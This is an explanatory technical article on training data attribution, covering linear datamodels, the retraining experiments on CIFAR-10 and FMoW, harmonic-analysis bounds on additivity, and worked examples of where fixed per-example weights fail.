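# How well linear models of training data predict retrained outcomes across architectures and tasks

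## Predicting a retrained model from the examples it was trained on

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model's behaviour depends on the individual examples in its training set. Its central question is what the model would have done with a given input if certain examples had been missing from the training set. Researchers can always find out by removing those examples and retraining from scratch, but they would like to skip the training run. One family of methods does this by assigning each training example a fixed number for the input in question. The prediction for a model trained on part of the data is then a constant plus the sum of the numbers for the examples that were kept.

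Some people want such forecasts to explain an output. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, lists "which instances caused this prediction?" among the basic questions that are hard to answer for modern models. Others want to remove data, such as mislabelled examples or "poison" planted by an attacker, and need to know beforehand what the deletion will change. Still others are choosing what to train on. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models that covers selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing a fact to the examples the model learned it from. Tracing a fact requires ranking the right examples at the top of a list, whereas deleting a thousand examples requires knowing their joint effect, so the sum of their predicted individual effects has to be accurate.

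### The subset function

Suppose the training set of n examples, the training procedure and all its settings stay fixed, and every model is tested on the same input, the *target example*. A model trained on a subset S of the training set then produces a numerical output on the target example. The *subset function* maps each subset S to this output, written f(S) here. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies this function.

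For a few simple models, f can be written down. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give the example of linear regression, where a closed formula expresses the loss on the target example in terms of the choice of training examples. Neural networks have no such formula, so each value of f requires a training run, and n examples have 2ⁿ subsets. Trying every combination is feasible with very few units. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, divided the removable part of a training set into eight training groups (sets of examples that are included or left out together) and retrained a small transformer on all 256 combinations. Thirty groups would give about 1.07 billion combinations. Ilyas and colleagues needed 17 seconds on one GPU to train a small image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs.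 At that speed, training on every combination of thirty groups would take one GPU nearly 580 years. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the number of its subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

Computing that function for every training subset is impractical, but one can sample it by training models on several thousand random subsets. Inferring its other values requires an assumption about its shape.

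### Fixed weights

The usual starting point is the *inclusion vector*, a string of n zeros and ones with a one in position j if training example j is in the subset. For a training set of A, B and C, the subset {A, C} becomes (1, 0, 1). The vector records which examples are present but not what they contain. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ModelPred*, objected that a predictor built on it cannot handle training examples from outside the original set and must be fitted afresh for every new target example. Their own predictor forecasts the trained parameters from the contents of the subset. But the inclusion vector has the same form whether the examples are photographs, sentences or rows of a table, so one can ask the same question about very different models.

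A *linear datamodel* is the simplest predictor that uses it:

g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

Here z is the inclusion vector, θ₀ is a constant, and θⱼ is the weight that example j adds to the prediction when it is present. The model thus uses n + 1 numbers to approximate 2ⁿ outputs, one for each possible subset. Ilyas and colleagues fit these numbers by regression, with the inclusion vectors of random subsets as inputs and the outputs of the retrained models as targets. The prediction is linear in z, but the network is still nonlinear in its inputs and parameters.

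The numbers in a linear datamodel can also come from *attribution scores*, which are any numbers a method gives training examples for their effect on the target example. An influence function, for example, estimates that effect from derivatives. An *additive prediction* is the sum of these scores, computed once, over the examples kept. Heidari and colleagues prove that every additive prediction has the form of a linear datamodel, however sophisticated the calculation of the scores, a result that follows almost directly from the definitions. Recomputing the scores for each new subset can avoid this form, but it loses most of the savings in computation.

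The additive form leaves out *interaction*, where the effect of one example or group depends on which others are present. Any subset function can be written exactly as a constant plus a weight for each example, a coefficient for each pair (multiplying zᵢzⱼ), one for each triple, and so on up to all n examples. The function is additive exactly when every coefficient on a product is zero.

### Three training examples

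Suppose the training set is A, B and C, and that eight training runs, one per subset, gave these outputs:

| Examples kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A adds 3 whenever it is included, B adds 1, and C subtracts 2 (it might be a picture from another class that resembles the target). The constant is 0. The first four runs would have been enough to predict the other four.

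Now let A and B be duplicates. Either is enough to teach the model what both contain, worth 4 units of output, and C separately adds 1:

| Examples kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best additive prediction | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Removing only A or only B from the full set leaves the output at 5, but removing both drops it to 1. No fixed weights reproduce this, because adding A raises the output by 4 if B is absent and by 0 if B is present. The output is 4(z_A + z_B − z_A z_B) + z_C, where the product term is the interaction. Heidari and colleagues write redundant data sources in the same way. They also treat the opposite case, z_A z_B alone, in which two pieces of information are valuable only together.

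The bottom row gives the best fit possible with fixed weights when all eight subsets count equally, with a constant of 1 and weights of 2, 2 and 1. Its predictions are off by exactly 1 for every subset, yet they account for 69 per cent of the variance in the outputs. It correctly predicts that removing both duplicates lowers the output by 4, but it also predicts that removing only one lowers the output by 2, when in fact the output doesn't change.

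Weights from *leave-one-out retraining* fail in a different way. This method measures each example's effect directly, by training again without it. From the full set it gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, all correct for single removals. But adding the two zeros wrongly predicts that deleting both duplicates would change nothing. More generally, *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) shows that every leave-one-out value is exactly zero in an idealised model where the data fall into clusters of two or more interchangeable points. In a toy dataset in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), the only point with a nonzero value is the one alone in its cluster. Real training sets seldom consist of exact copies, but they contain many similar examples, and according to Hammoudeh and Lowd the effect of a coherent group is often larger than the sum of its members' separate effects.

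The best weights also depend on how one samples the subsets. If each example stays with probability p, independently of the others, the least-squares weight on each duplicate is 4(1 − p), which is 2 when half the data stay and 0.4 when nine tenths stay. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large random subsets nearly always contain plenty of other planes on blue skies, so the output hardly changes and no single picture gets much weight, though together they may matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes miss the whole group, and the regression then divides the group's effect among its members. For a given target example, a training set therefore has a separate linear datamodel for each way of drawing subsets.

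### Which output, and how much of it is noise

The model's output can be measured in several ways. For a classifier, the crudest measure is correctness, which is 1 if the model gets the target example right and 0 if it does not. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) uses the average of correctness over training runs, which is the chance that a newly trained model is right. Other measures are the probability p that the model gives to the correct class, the cross-entropy loss, −log p, and the *margin*. The margin is defined either as the correct class's logit (the raw score a network computes before converting scores to probabilities) minus the highest other logit, or as the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)). These definitions are equal when there are only two classes. For a regression model, the natural choices are the predicted value and its squared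 error.

This choice can settle whether a subset function is additive. Suppose that two training examples each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0:

| Examples kept | Log-odds | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| one | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| both | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The two examples don't interact in log-odds, but in probability, whichever comes first adds 38 percentage points and the other only 10, even though the training runs are the same. Correctness has the further problem that it often doesn't vary between models. Ilyas and colleagues found that on over 30 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images, either every model they trained was right or every one was wrong, which leaves a regression no variation to fit. They chose the logit margin after training 200 models on one fixed subset and checking whether each candidate output was normally distributed around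 its average, the pattern that suits least squares. Only the margin passed, though they call the test a heuristic, neither necessary nor sufficient. A close linear fit to margins is therefore no evidence of an equally close fit to losses or probabilities.

The scatter among those 200 models is itself a difficulty. Two runs on identical data produce different models because they start from different random parameters and take the examples in a different order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as a draw from a distribution that the dataset determines. Most work tries to predict the mean of that distribution, but the mean can miss changes in spread. In a small regression task from the paper, removing one training point moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models far more spread out.

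For forecasts of the mean, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error in two:

expected squared error = (forecast − mean output)² + variance of the output between runs

A better forecast shrinks the first term. The second term is *retraining noise*, which no forecast based on the data alone can reduce. If noise contributes as much variance as the choice of subset does, even a perfect forecast of the mean explains only half the variance in single runs. A weak match with retrained models may therefore come from interactions, badly estimated weights or noise, and an experiment has to tell these apart. Averaging several runs per subset reduces the noise. Fixing the random seed removes it, but the forecast then applies only to runs with that seed, not to the training procedure in general.

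Averaging takes many training runs. One experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of just 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one full model and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Feldman and Zhang estimated that measuring the effect of removing each example from a dataset of 50,000, to a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of runs. Using fewer runs is risky because, as *f-INE* (2025) points out, data that look harmless to delete after one run may turn out to matter in the next. Training on random subsets is much more efficient than removing one example at a time, because every run provides information about all the examples at once.

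### How far the result reaches

In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues found that linear datamodels closely predicted the outputs of retrained image classifiers when they used random training subsets, the logit margin and a very large number of training runs. They did not derive this result from theory. They wrote that they had "very little justification" for expecting a linear function to capture the whole of training, and left the reason as an open question. Small image classifiers provide limited evidence, though, and most people who want such predictions today want them for other models, especially language models.

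Whether the result carries over depends on three claims, and one can be true while another is false. The first is that a good linear fit to the subset function exists. The second is that the fit can be estimated with a practical amount of compute. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes datamodels as computationally demanding because they require training many models, and *Concept Influence* (2026) calls the older retraining methods, including leave-one-out, prohibitive even for small models. The third claim is that a particular method that uses only one or a few trained models finds the right weights. In the table with the duplicates, a fair linear fit exists and eight training runs are enough to find it, but the leave-one-out scores still give the wrong weights. For a large language model, scores can be computed without retraining, but hardly anyone has the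 compute to do the retraining that would show whether any set of fixed weights fits.

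## The original experiments on image classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues used two sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and Functional Map of the World (FMoW). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. FMoW contains satellite images labelled by land use, such as ports and arenas. Ilyas and colleagues used only the FMoW images from 2012, which gave them 21,404 for training and 3,138 for testing, in 62 classes. They fitted a linear datamodel for every image in both sets, including the training images. For CIFAR-10 this meant 60,000 datamodels with 50,000 weights each.

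### From random subsets to weights

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed fraction of the training set, with every subset of that size equally likely.
2. Train a new network on it.
3. Run the network on every target example and record the logit margin.
4. After many repetitions, fit a linear datamodel for each target example by regressing its recorded margins on the inclusion vectors.
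5. Compare the datamodel's predictions with the margins of networks trained on new random subsets that played no part in the fit.

The same pool of trained networks is used to fit the datamodel for every target example, so fitting 60,000 datamodels takes hardly more training runs than fitting one. When the target was itself a training image, its datamodel was fit using only the networks that had not trained on that image.

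They repeated the procedure at several subset fractions and trained nearly four million networks in all:

| Share of training set kept | CIFAR-10 networks | Their accuracy | FMoW networks | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | – |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

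The experiments used ResNet-9s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18s on FMoW. Both are convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. ResNet-9 is smaller, and the version used in the experiments trains unusually fast. A machine with eight GPUs can train about 40,000 of them a day on half of CIFAR-10, so it would need roughly a week to train the 300,000 networks that used half the data.

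The regression is a penalised form of least squares. With m networks, inclusion vectors zᵢ and recorded margins yᵢ, it chooses the constant and the weights that minimise

(1/m) Σᵢ (θ₀ + θ·zᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of every weight and drives many weights to exactly zero. Ilyas and colleagues used it because they expected most training images to be irrelevant to any one target. For each target, they tried 100 values of λ, chose the one that predicted best on 50,000 held-out networks, and then refitted using all the networks.

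The penalty greatly reduced the number of networks that had to be trained. Without it, weights fitted to 300,000 networks predicted outcomes on new subsets less accurately than weights fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ. Even six training runs per weight were too few for ordinary least squares, because it fitted the retraining noise along with the effects of the data. The regressions were so large that standard software ran out of memory or failed to finish in a reasonable time, so the team wrote its own solver.

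### How close the fit was

In the main result, on CIFAR-10 with half the training set kept, the predicted margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with the actual ones across the test images and new random subsets. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. To reduce noise, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each new subset and averaged their margins.

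This figure pools all the test images. Some images are easy or hard whichever half of the data a network is trained on, so a datamodel could score well by predicting only each image's average. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three randomly chosen test images separately and found that the straight-line relation held within each.

They then compared the datamodels' prediction error with the floor set by retraining noise, which they estimated by averaging the variance between networks trained on the same subset. Their plot shows both as the number of networks grows, but they don't quantify the remaining gap. Any gap would combine the effect of interactions between training examples, which a linear model can't capture, with errors in the estimated weights.

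The appendices report a much lower correlation of 0.32 for datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks, calculated separately for each of the 10,000 test images and then averaged. This is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values, and the outputs appear to come from single networks rather than averages of 100.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the headline. If the forecasts were perfect, a correlation of 0.32 would mean that the choice of subset explains about a tenth of the variance between single networks and that retraining noise explains the rest. Averaging 100 networks per subset would then raise the correlation to about 0.96. But if noise explained only half the variance, 0.32 would imply a correlation of 0.45 with the mean margin. (Both calculations treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one.) The published noise floor is an average over all the test images,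 so we can't tell from it which case is closer for a particular image.

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) later estimated how much of the subset function the best linear datamodel would miss, without fitting one. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the missing part was less than a tenth of the mean squared margin. The fit was worst for examples near the boundary between right and wrong answers. Because the mean squared margin includes the constant term, an image that every network classifies confidently can score well even if the weights explain little of the variation between subsets.

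### An earlier estimator turns out to be a linear datamodel

The project began with 5,000 trained networks supplied by Feldman and Zhang, who had wanted to find pairs of images in which a training image strongly affects a test image. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70 per cent subsets of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and 2,000 on subsets of the larger ImageNet collection. For each pair, they calculated the share of networks trained with the training image that classified the test image correctly, then subtracted the corresponding share for networks trained without it.

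Computing these differences involves no regression or forecast, but Ilyas and colleagues proved that they match the least-squares weights for predicting correctness, up to a constant factor, when each network trains on a random half of the data and the number of networks is unlimited. In random halves of a large training set, whether one example is included is almost unrelated to whether any other is, so least squares has no overlapping effects to separate and each weight reduces to a comparison of two averages.

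With a limited number of networks the two approaches give very different results. Ilyas and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

| How they estimated the weights | Networks | Output | Average rank correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | correctness | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | correctness | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
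| L1-penalised regression | 100,000 | margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

AUC is the chance that the forecast ranks a network that gets the target right above one that gets it wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5. It compares the two outputs more fairly because all four rows are scored on the same task. Recording margins instead of correctness brought the largest gain, which is consistent with the mathematical reasons to expect margins to suit a linear fit.

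Estimating the weights with penalised regression instead of a difference of averages also improved the result, from 0.213 to 0.320. The number of networks and the output stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from better estimation. Someone who had tried only the difference of averages might have concluded that linear datamodels fit these networks poorly, even though the same training runs could yield better weights.

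Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features, and retrained only the final layer on each subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but the influence estimates were much worse, and most of the strongly linked pairs no longer looked alike. The network had already learned its features from the whole training set, so leaving an image out when retraining the final layer removed little of its effect.

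### Removing chosen images

People who want to explain a prediction or clean a dataset usually want to know what would happen if certain images were removed from an otherwise complete training set. A random half of the set would lack all of 100 given images only about once in 10³⁰ draws, so weights fitted to random halves were not guaranteed to predict the effect of such removals.

Ilyas and colleagues tested such removals on 300 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from FMoW. For each test image, they chose sets of training images in five ways. One set had the most positive datamodel weights and another had the most negative. The other three ranked highest by influence functions, by TracIn (which compares the gradients of two examples at several points during training), and by similarity in a trained network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the sets ranged from 10 to 1,280 images, or 0.02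 to 2.6 per cent of the training data.

The datamodel's forecast of the change in margin is the sum of the weights of the removed images. To measure the actual change, they trained up to 20 networks without those images and compared the average margin with that of networks trained on everything. The results, pooled over targets, set sizes and methods of selection, were:

| | CIFAR-10 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
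| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The CIFAR-10 forecasts use weights fitted to subsets with 50 per cent of the training data, and the FMoW forecasts use weights fitted to 75 per cent subsets. In plots of five individual targets, the actual change was also roughly linear in the predicted change.

This is stronger evidence of additivity than the random subsets provide, because the removals concentrate on the images that matter most to a target, and those images often resemble one another. However, the data pool large removals that have large effects with small removals that change almost nothing.

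Ilyas and colleagues then looked for removals whose effects the linear models would predict poorly. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the points scattered more widely but the overall correlation stayed high. The correlation fell somewhat, but not drastically, when they removed groups of images that influence functions and TracIn rated as most helpful or most harmful.

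Another test removed up to 2,560 images whose weights were exactly zero, and the margin barely changed, as predicted. This shows that most zero-weight images are unimportant, but it is much less informative about near-duplicates. Removing a whole group of similar images might change the margin, but Ilyas and colleagues picked at random among the zero-weight images, so they would seldom have removed an entire group.

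They also tested whether weights fitted to one architecture work for another by repeating the CIFAR-10 removals with ResNet-18 while keeping the forecasts from ResNet-9. The forecasts remained accurate, though somewhat less so. Feldman and Zhang had earlier found that ResNet-50, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet produced similar lists of strongly linked pairs on CIFAR-100, and that the lists differed more between architectures whose accuracy differed more. All of these architectures are convolutional networks. How well a linear model fits ResNet-18's own subset function is a separate question, which the FMoW experiments test.

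### How few removals change a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to search for small sets of training images that a correct prediction depends on. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the 10 training images with the largest weights, then the top 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, and trained 20 networks each time. They then interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero.

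Taking out exactly that many images produced a negative average margin for only 67 per cent of the targets. They therefore increased every estimate by a fifth, after which 92 per cent passed. (A negative average margin doesn't guarantee that most networks get the image wrong, but it is a natural threshold.)

Ilyas and colleagues write in the introduction that fewer than 200 removals are enough for half of the test images, but in the results section they put the figure at 250 or fewer. They don't explain the difference, but it is close to the extra fifth, which may be the reason for it. They describe both numbers as 0.4 per cent of the training set, which is right for 200, but 250 would be 0.5 per cent. In the conference version, they give 4 per cent for the 200 images, which is ten times too high.

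For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough to flip the prediction. The best alternative method for choosing images needed to remove more than 600 to do the same. In their conference slides, Ilyas and colleagues show a picture that networks classify as a boat with 71 per cent confidence, and as an airplane once nine training images are removed. Changing labels had an even stronger effect than removing images. For half of the test images, giving 35 well-chosen training images the same wrong label was enough to flip the prediction.

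These flips are limited evidence of additivity, because the search only requires the weights to rank the most influential images near the top, and retraining then confirms the flip. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a check that does depend on sums of weights. They counted how many of the largest weights must be added together to exceed a target's average margin, which requires no further training. These counts correlated highly with the estimates from retraining.

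### The subset fraction

The choice of subset fraction changed which training images got the most weight. For one CIFAR-10 test image, a set of near-duplicates got the largest weights at a fraction of 10 per cent but not at 50 per cent. For other test images, the regression at 50 per cent identified training images that it missed at 10 per cent. Some predictions depend on just a few unusual training images, and small subsets omit so many other images that the regression has trouble isolating the effect of those few.

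Ilyas and colleagues studied the effect in a simulation that let them control the size of the groups. They fitted linear regressions to 125 data points with 150 yes-or-no features, some shared by a tenth of the points and others by up to half. Then they removed all the points with a given feature and compared the actual change in a prediction with the datamodel's forecast. Datamodels estimated from large subsets of the data gave the best forecasts for rare features, while those estimated from small subsets did best for common ones. Estimation error was negligible with a million random subsets, so the differences came from the datamodel's additive form.

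An older mathematical result explains why the weights change with α. Suppose each training example j is kept independently with probability pⱼ, and let F(p₁, …, pₙ) be the expected output. The slope of F with respect to pⱼ is the average output when example j is present minus the average when it is absent. Fitting a linear datamodel at fraction α very nearly measures these slopes at the point where every probability equals α. Because F is curved, its slopes vary from point to point, and the datamodel is most reliable near the point where it was fitted.

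For each of the two duplicates, whose joint effect is 4 units, this slope equals the least-squares weight, 4(1 − α). Its average over all fractions α is 2, half the joint effect. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect among contributors.

If a subset function were exactly additive, its linear weights would be the same whatever fraction of the training data was sampled. Weights that change with the fraction are therefore a sign that training examples interact, even where the linear model fits closely at each fraction. On CIFAR-10, part of the change may also come from using different regularization penalties and numbers of networks at each fraction.

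Saunshi and colleagues point out that an arbitrary function could behave very differently on subsets containing fractions 0.5 and 0.6 of the training data. They think trained networks probably don't change much when the training set grows by 20 per cent, but leave proving this to future work.

The best fraction of the training set to use also depends on the purpose. Feldman and Zhang wanted to approximate the effect of removing one image from the full training set, which favours large subsets. But they needed enough networks trained without each image, so they settled on 70 per cent as a compromise.

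### Limits and fixed conditions

Ilyas and colleagues did not expect their datamodels to be right for every subset, because they might not have trained enough networks to find the best weights and because the true function might not be linear. Partly for this reason, they fitted weights at several fractions of the training set, and found that each fraction did better on some kinds of removal and worse on others.

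The experiments also varied little besides the training subset. The networks were all convolutional and all classified images into a fixed set of classes. The accurate forecasts were of margins, which don't exist for models that predict a quantity or generate a picture. The largest training set had 50,000 examples, far fewer than language models typically use, and training lasted at most 24 passes through the data. Every network started from random parameters. This was deliberate for FMoW, where pretraining on ImageNet would have improved accuracy but also introduced the effects of images outside the training set under study.

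## Mathematical reasons for linearity and for its failure

Ilyas and colleagues left open why fixed weights predict retrained networks so well. Later in 2022, Saunshi and colleagues offered an explanation using harmonic analysis, which splits a function into simple components. They treat the network as a black box and rely only on the randomness of the training subsets.

### Splitting the subset function into orders

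Suppose each training example enters the subset independently with probability p. (Ilyas and colleagues fixed the size of the subset instead, which makes almost no difference in a large training set.) Let f(z) be the output on the target example averaged over many training runs, so that retraining noise drops out. For each example i, define a rescaled inclusion variable with mean 0 and variance 1:

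uᵢ = (zᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

For every set A of training examples, let φ_A be the product of the uᵢ of its members, with φ_A = 1 for the empty set. These 2ⁿ products form an *orthonormal basis*. Each has a mean square of 1 over random subsets, and any two different ones multiply to something that averages zero. Every subset function is a unique weighted sum of them:

f(z) = Σ_A c_A φ_A(z)

The order of a term is the number of examples in A. The order-zero coefficient is the mean output, the order-one terms are the effects of single examples, and terms of order two or more are interactions. These coefficients change with p, unlike the coefficients on plain products such as zᵢzⱼ.

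Because the terms are orthonormal, the mean squared output equals the sum of all the c_A². The best linear datamodel keeps the terms of order zero and one, and its mean squared error is the sum of c_A² over the remaining terms. Its weight on example i is cᵢ/√(p(1 − p)), which equals the average effect of adding that example. Ilyas and colleagues had proved this link between weights and average effects for random halves of the training data, and Saunshi and colleagues extended it to every p. They also showed that, with unlimited training runs, an L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ/(2p(1 − p)), stopping at zero. This cannot improve the fit, so the penalty helps only when training runs are limited.

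Take the earlier training set in which A and B are duplicates and C is separate. With p = ½ each uᵢ is +1 or −1, and the expansion is

f = 3.5 + u_A + u_B + 0.5u_C − u_A u_B

The squared coefficients are 12.25, 1, 1, 0.25 and 1, which total 15.5. The last is the error of the best linear fit. Without the 12.25 from the mean, the total is 3.25. The fixed weights account for 2.25 of this, the same 69 per cent as before.

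This algebra holds for any numerical function of a subset, including functions made up entirely of interaction terms, so it can't explain why the higher-order terms should be small for neural networks.

### Noise stability

To argue that they are small, Saunshi and colleagues compare models trained on overlapping data. Draw a random subset z. Then make a second subset z′ by redrawing each example's membership with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise leaving it alone. At ρ = 1 the subsets are identical, and at ρ = 0 they are independent. *Noise stability* is the average product of the two outputs:

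h(ρ) = E[f(z) f(z′)] = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

Here Bₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients of order k. Each uᵢ has correlation ρ with its counterpart in the second subset, so a product of k of them has correlation ρᵏ. Dividing h(ρ) by h(1), the mean squared output, gives the normalised noise stability h̄(ρ). In this average the terms of order zero and one keep at most their full weight, while the higher terms keep at most a fraction ρ². Rearranging gives a bound on the *normalised residual*, which is the linear fit's mean squared error divided by the mean squared output:

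normalised residual ≤ (1 − h̄(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²)

If changing much of the training data barely changes the output, the best linear fit must have a small error. Saunshi and colleagues think the output should be this stable when the training set is large. They consider two subsets that share a common core and differ only in the random examples added to it. Networks trained on these subsets should behave much alike on a test input.

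The argument's weakness is that it works mainly through the mean. A constant output is perfectly stable and trivially linear. After subtracting the mean, h̄(ρ) can't exceed ρ, so the bound is at least 1/(1 + ρ), which is never below one half. The bound can therefore show that the error is small relative to the output, but not that fixed weights explain more than half of the variation between subsets, which is what a forecast of retrained models has to predict.

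### Estimating the residual without fitting weights

Noise stability at several values of ρ contains more information than at one, because h is a polynomial whose coefficients are the quantities of interest. Saunshi and colleagues use this to measure how good the best linear datamodel would be without finding it:

1. Train networks on pairs of subsets for a few small values of ρ, and average the products of their outputs.
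2. Fit a quadratic with non-negative coefficients to these averages, which gives estimates of B₀ and B₁.
3. Estimate h(1), the mean squared output.
4. Subtract B₀ and B₁ from it. What remains is the error of the best linear fit.

If the output of f is bounded, estimating the residual to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations of f, regardless of the training set size n. Finding the weights themselves by ordinary regression can take on the order of n/ε² evaluations, though fewer suffice if most weights are zero. When n is large, checking whether a good linear fit exists can therefore take far fewer evaluations than finding it.

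*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) adapts the method to check someone else's scores. For example, people who are paid according to the influence of their data could test whether a company's scores are close to the best possible without computing any themselves. The company does some of the work on request, so the checker needs only on the order of 1/ε² training runs.

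Saunshi and colleagues tried the estimate on CIFAR-10, with a pool of 10,000 training images, p = ½ and the logit margin as the output. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks on every subset, or 12,000 networks per value. The networks reached about 71 per cent accuracy. As already mentioned, the normalised residual was below 0.1 for almost half of the test images. Estimates from two different choices of ρ had a rank correlation of about 0.8, so the figures for individual images are still somewhat noisy.

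An example shows how much the squared mean, B₀, in the denominator matters. Suppose that for three images the margin varies between subsets with a variance of 1, and that interactions always cause 30 per cent of that variance:

| Average margin | Mean squared margin | Normalised residual | Variance that fixed weights miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.03 | 30% |

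The effects of the data are equally non-additive in every row, so the poor fit near the decision boundary could come partly or wholly from the normalisation.

The experiment's results suggest that the mean dominates. For about 44 per cent of the images, normalised noise stability was above 0.9. Because ρ was no higher than 0.2, the squared mean must make up at least 87.5 per cent of the mean squared margin for these images. Their normalised residual therefore could not have exceeded 0.125, even if fixed weights had explained none of the variation. Dividing the residual by h(1) − B₀ instead would give the share of variance that the fixed weights miss, and the method already estimates both quantities.

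Retraining noise can push the estimate the other way. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares the variance between runs on the same data with the variance caused by the choice of subset. The median ratio of the first to the second was 3.43 for margins of ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10, but 0.19 and 0.39 in two experiments with language models. At a ratio of 3.43, averaging ten networks still leaves noise with about a third of the variance caused by the choice of subset. Squaring that average to estimate h(1) would count the leftover noise as interaction. Multiplying the averages of two separate batches of runs would avoid the problem.

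### When an answer needs several related examples

Saunshi and colleagues also constructed a case in which additivity fails badly. Suppose a network gets the target right only if its training subset contains more than half of a group of related examples. Let the group have 11 members, so that the network needs at least six, and let the output be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best fixed weights and their accuracy then follow from the binomial distribution:

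| | Half the data kept | Nine tenths kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 0.50 | 0.9997 |
| Weight on each related example | 0.246 | 0.0015 |
| Variance that fixed weights explain | 67% | 0.7% |
| Normalised residual | 0.17 | 0.0003 |
| Forecast drop after removing five of the group | 0.62 | 0.007 |
| Actual average drop | 0.48 | 0.47 |

One more example changes the answer only when exactly five of the other ten are present. This happens in a quarter of random halves but almost never when nine tenths of the data stay, so at that fraction the weights nearly vanish and the forecast for removing five is about 70 times too small. The normalised residual nevertheless makes the useless fit look far better than the serviceable one. Saunshi and colleagues show that the shortfall can grow exponentially with the number of examples removed. (Their formula relies on approximations for large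 groups and would put it at 125 times in this small case.)

A gentler version replaces the sudden jump with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a probability. Let the log-odds of a right answer be 2k − 11 when k of the related examples are present:

| Related examples present | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 11 | 9 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability | 99.998% | 99.988% | 99.3% | 73.1% | 26.9% |

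Removing one of the 11 examples lowers the probability by about 0.01 percentage points, while removing five lowers it by 27 points, roughly 500 times the sum of five single removals. On the log-odds scale, removing one lowers the value by 2 and removing five lowers it by 10, so the effects are exactly additive. This is a good reason to record margins, as Ilyas and colleagues did. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a widely used attribution method of the same name, also favours the log-odds over the loss, on the grounds that the loss is a highly non-linear function of the model's output.

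But the log-odds in the example are additive only because it applies a sigmoid to a sum, and taking log-odds undoes the sigmoid. Near-duplicate training examples that give a network the same information can interact in log-odds too. In the version with a sudden jump, the log-odds are infinite, so changing the scale doesn't help. Other outputs have no equivalent remedy. If a regression model's prediction is additive, its squared error contains a product for every pair of training examples that affect the prediction.

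Random subsets of the training data almost never exclude every example in a chosen group, so a linear model can fit them well and still make large errors when the whole group is removed. For a group of m examples, Saunshi and colleagues bound the error in the predicted average effect of removing it by √B/(1 − p)^(m/2), where B is the mean squared error of the best linear fit and p is the probability that a subset includes each example. With random halves and 20 removals, this allows an error 1,024 times the root mean squared error of the fit. Errors were far below this worst case in the removals that Ilyas and colleagues tested, and the bound doesn't explain why their forecasts stayed accurate for hundreds of images.

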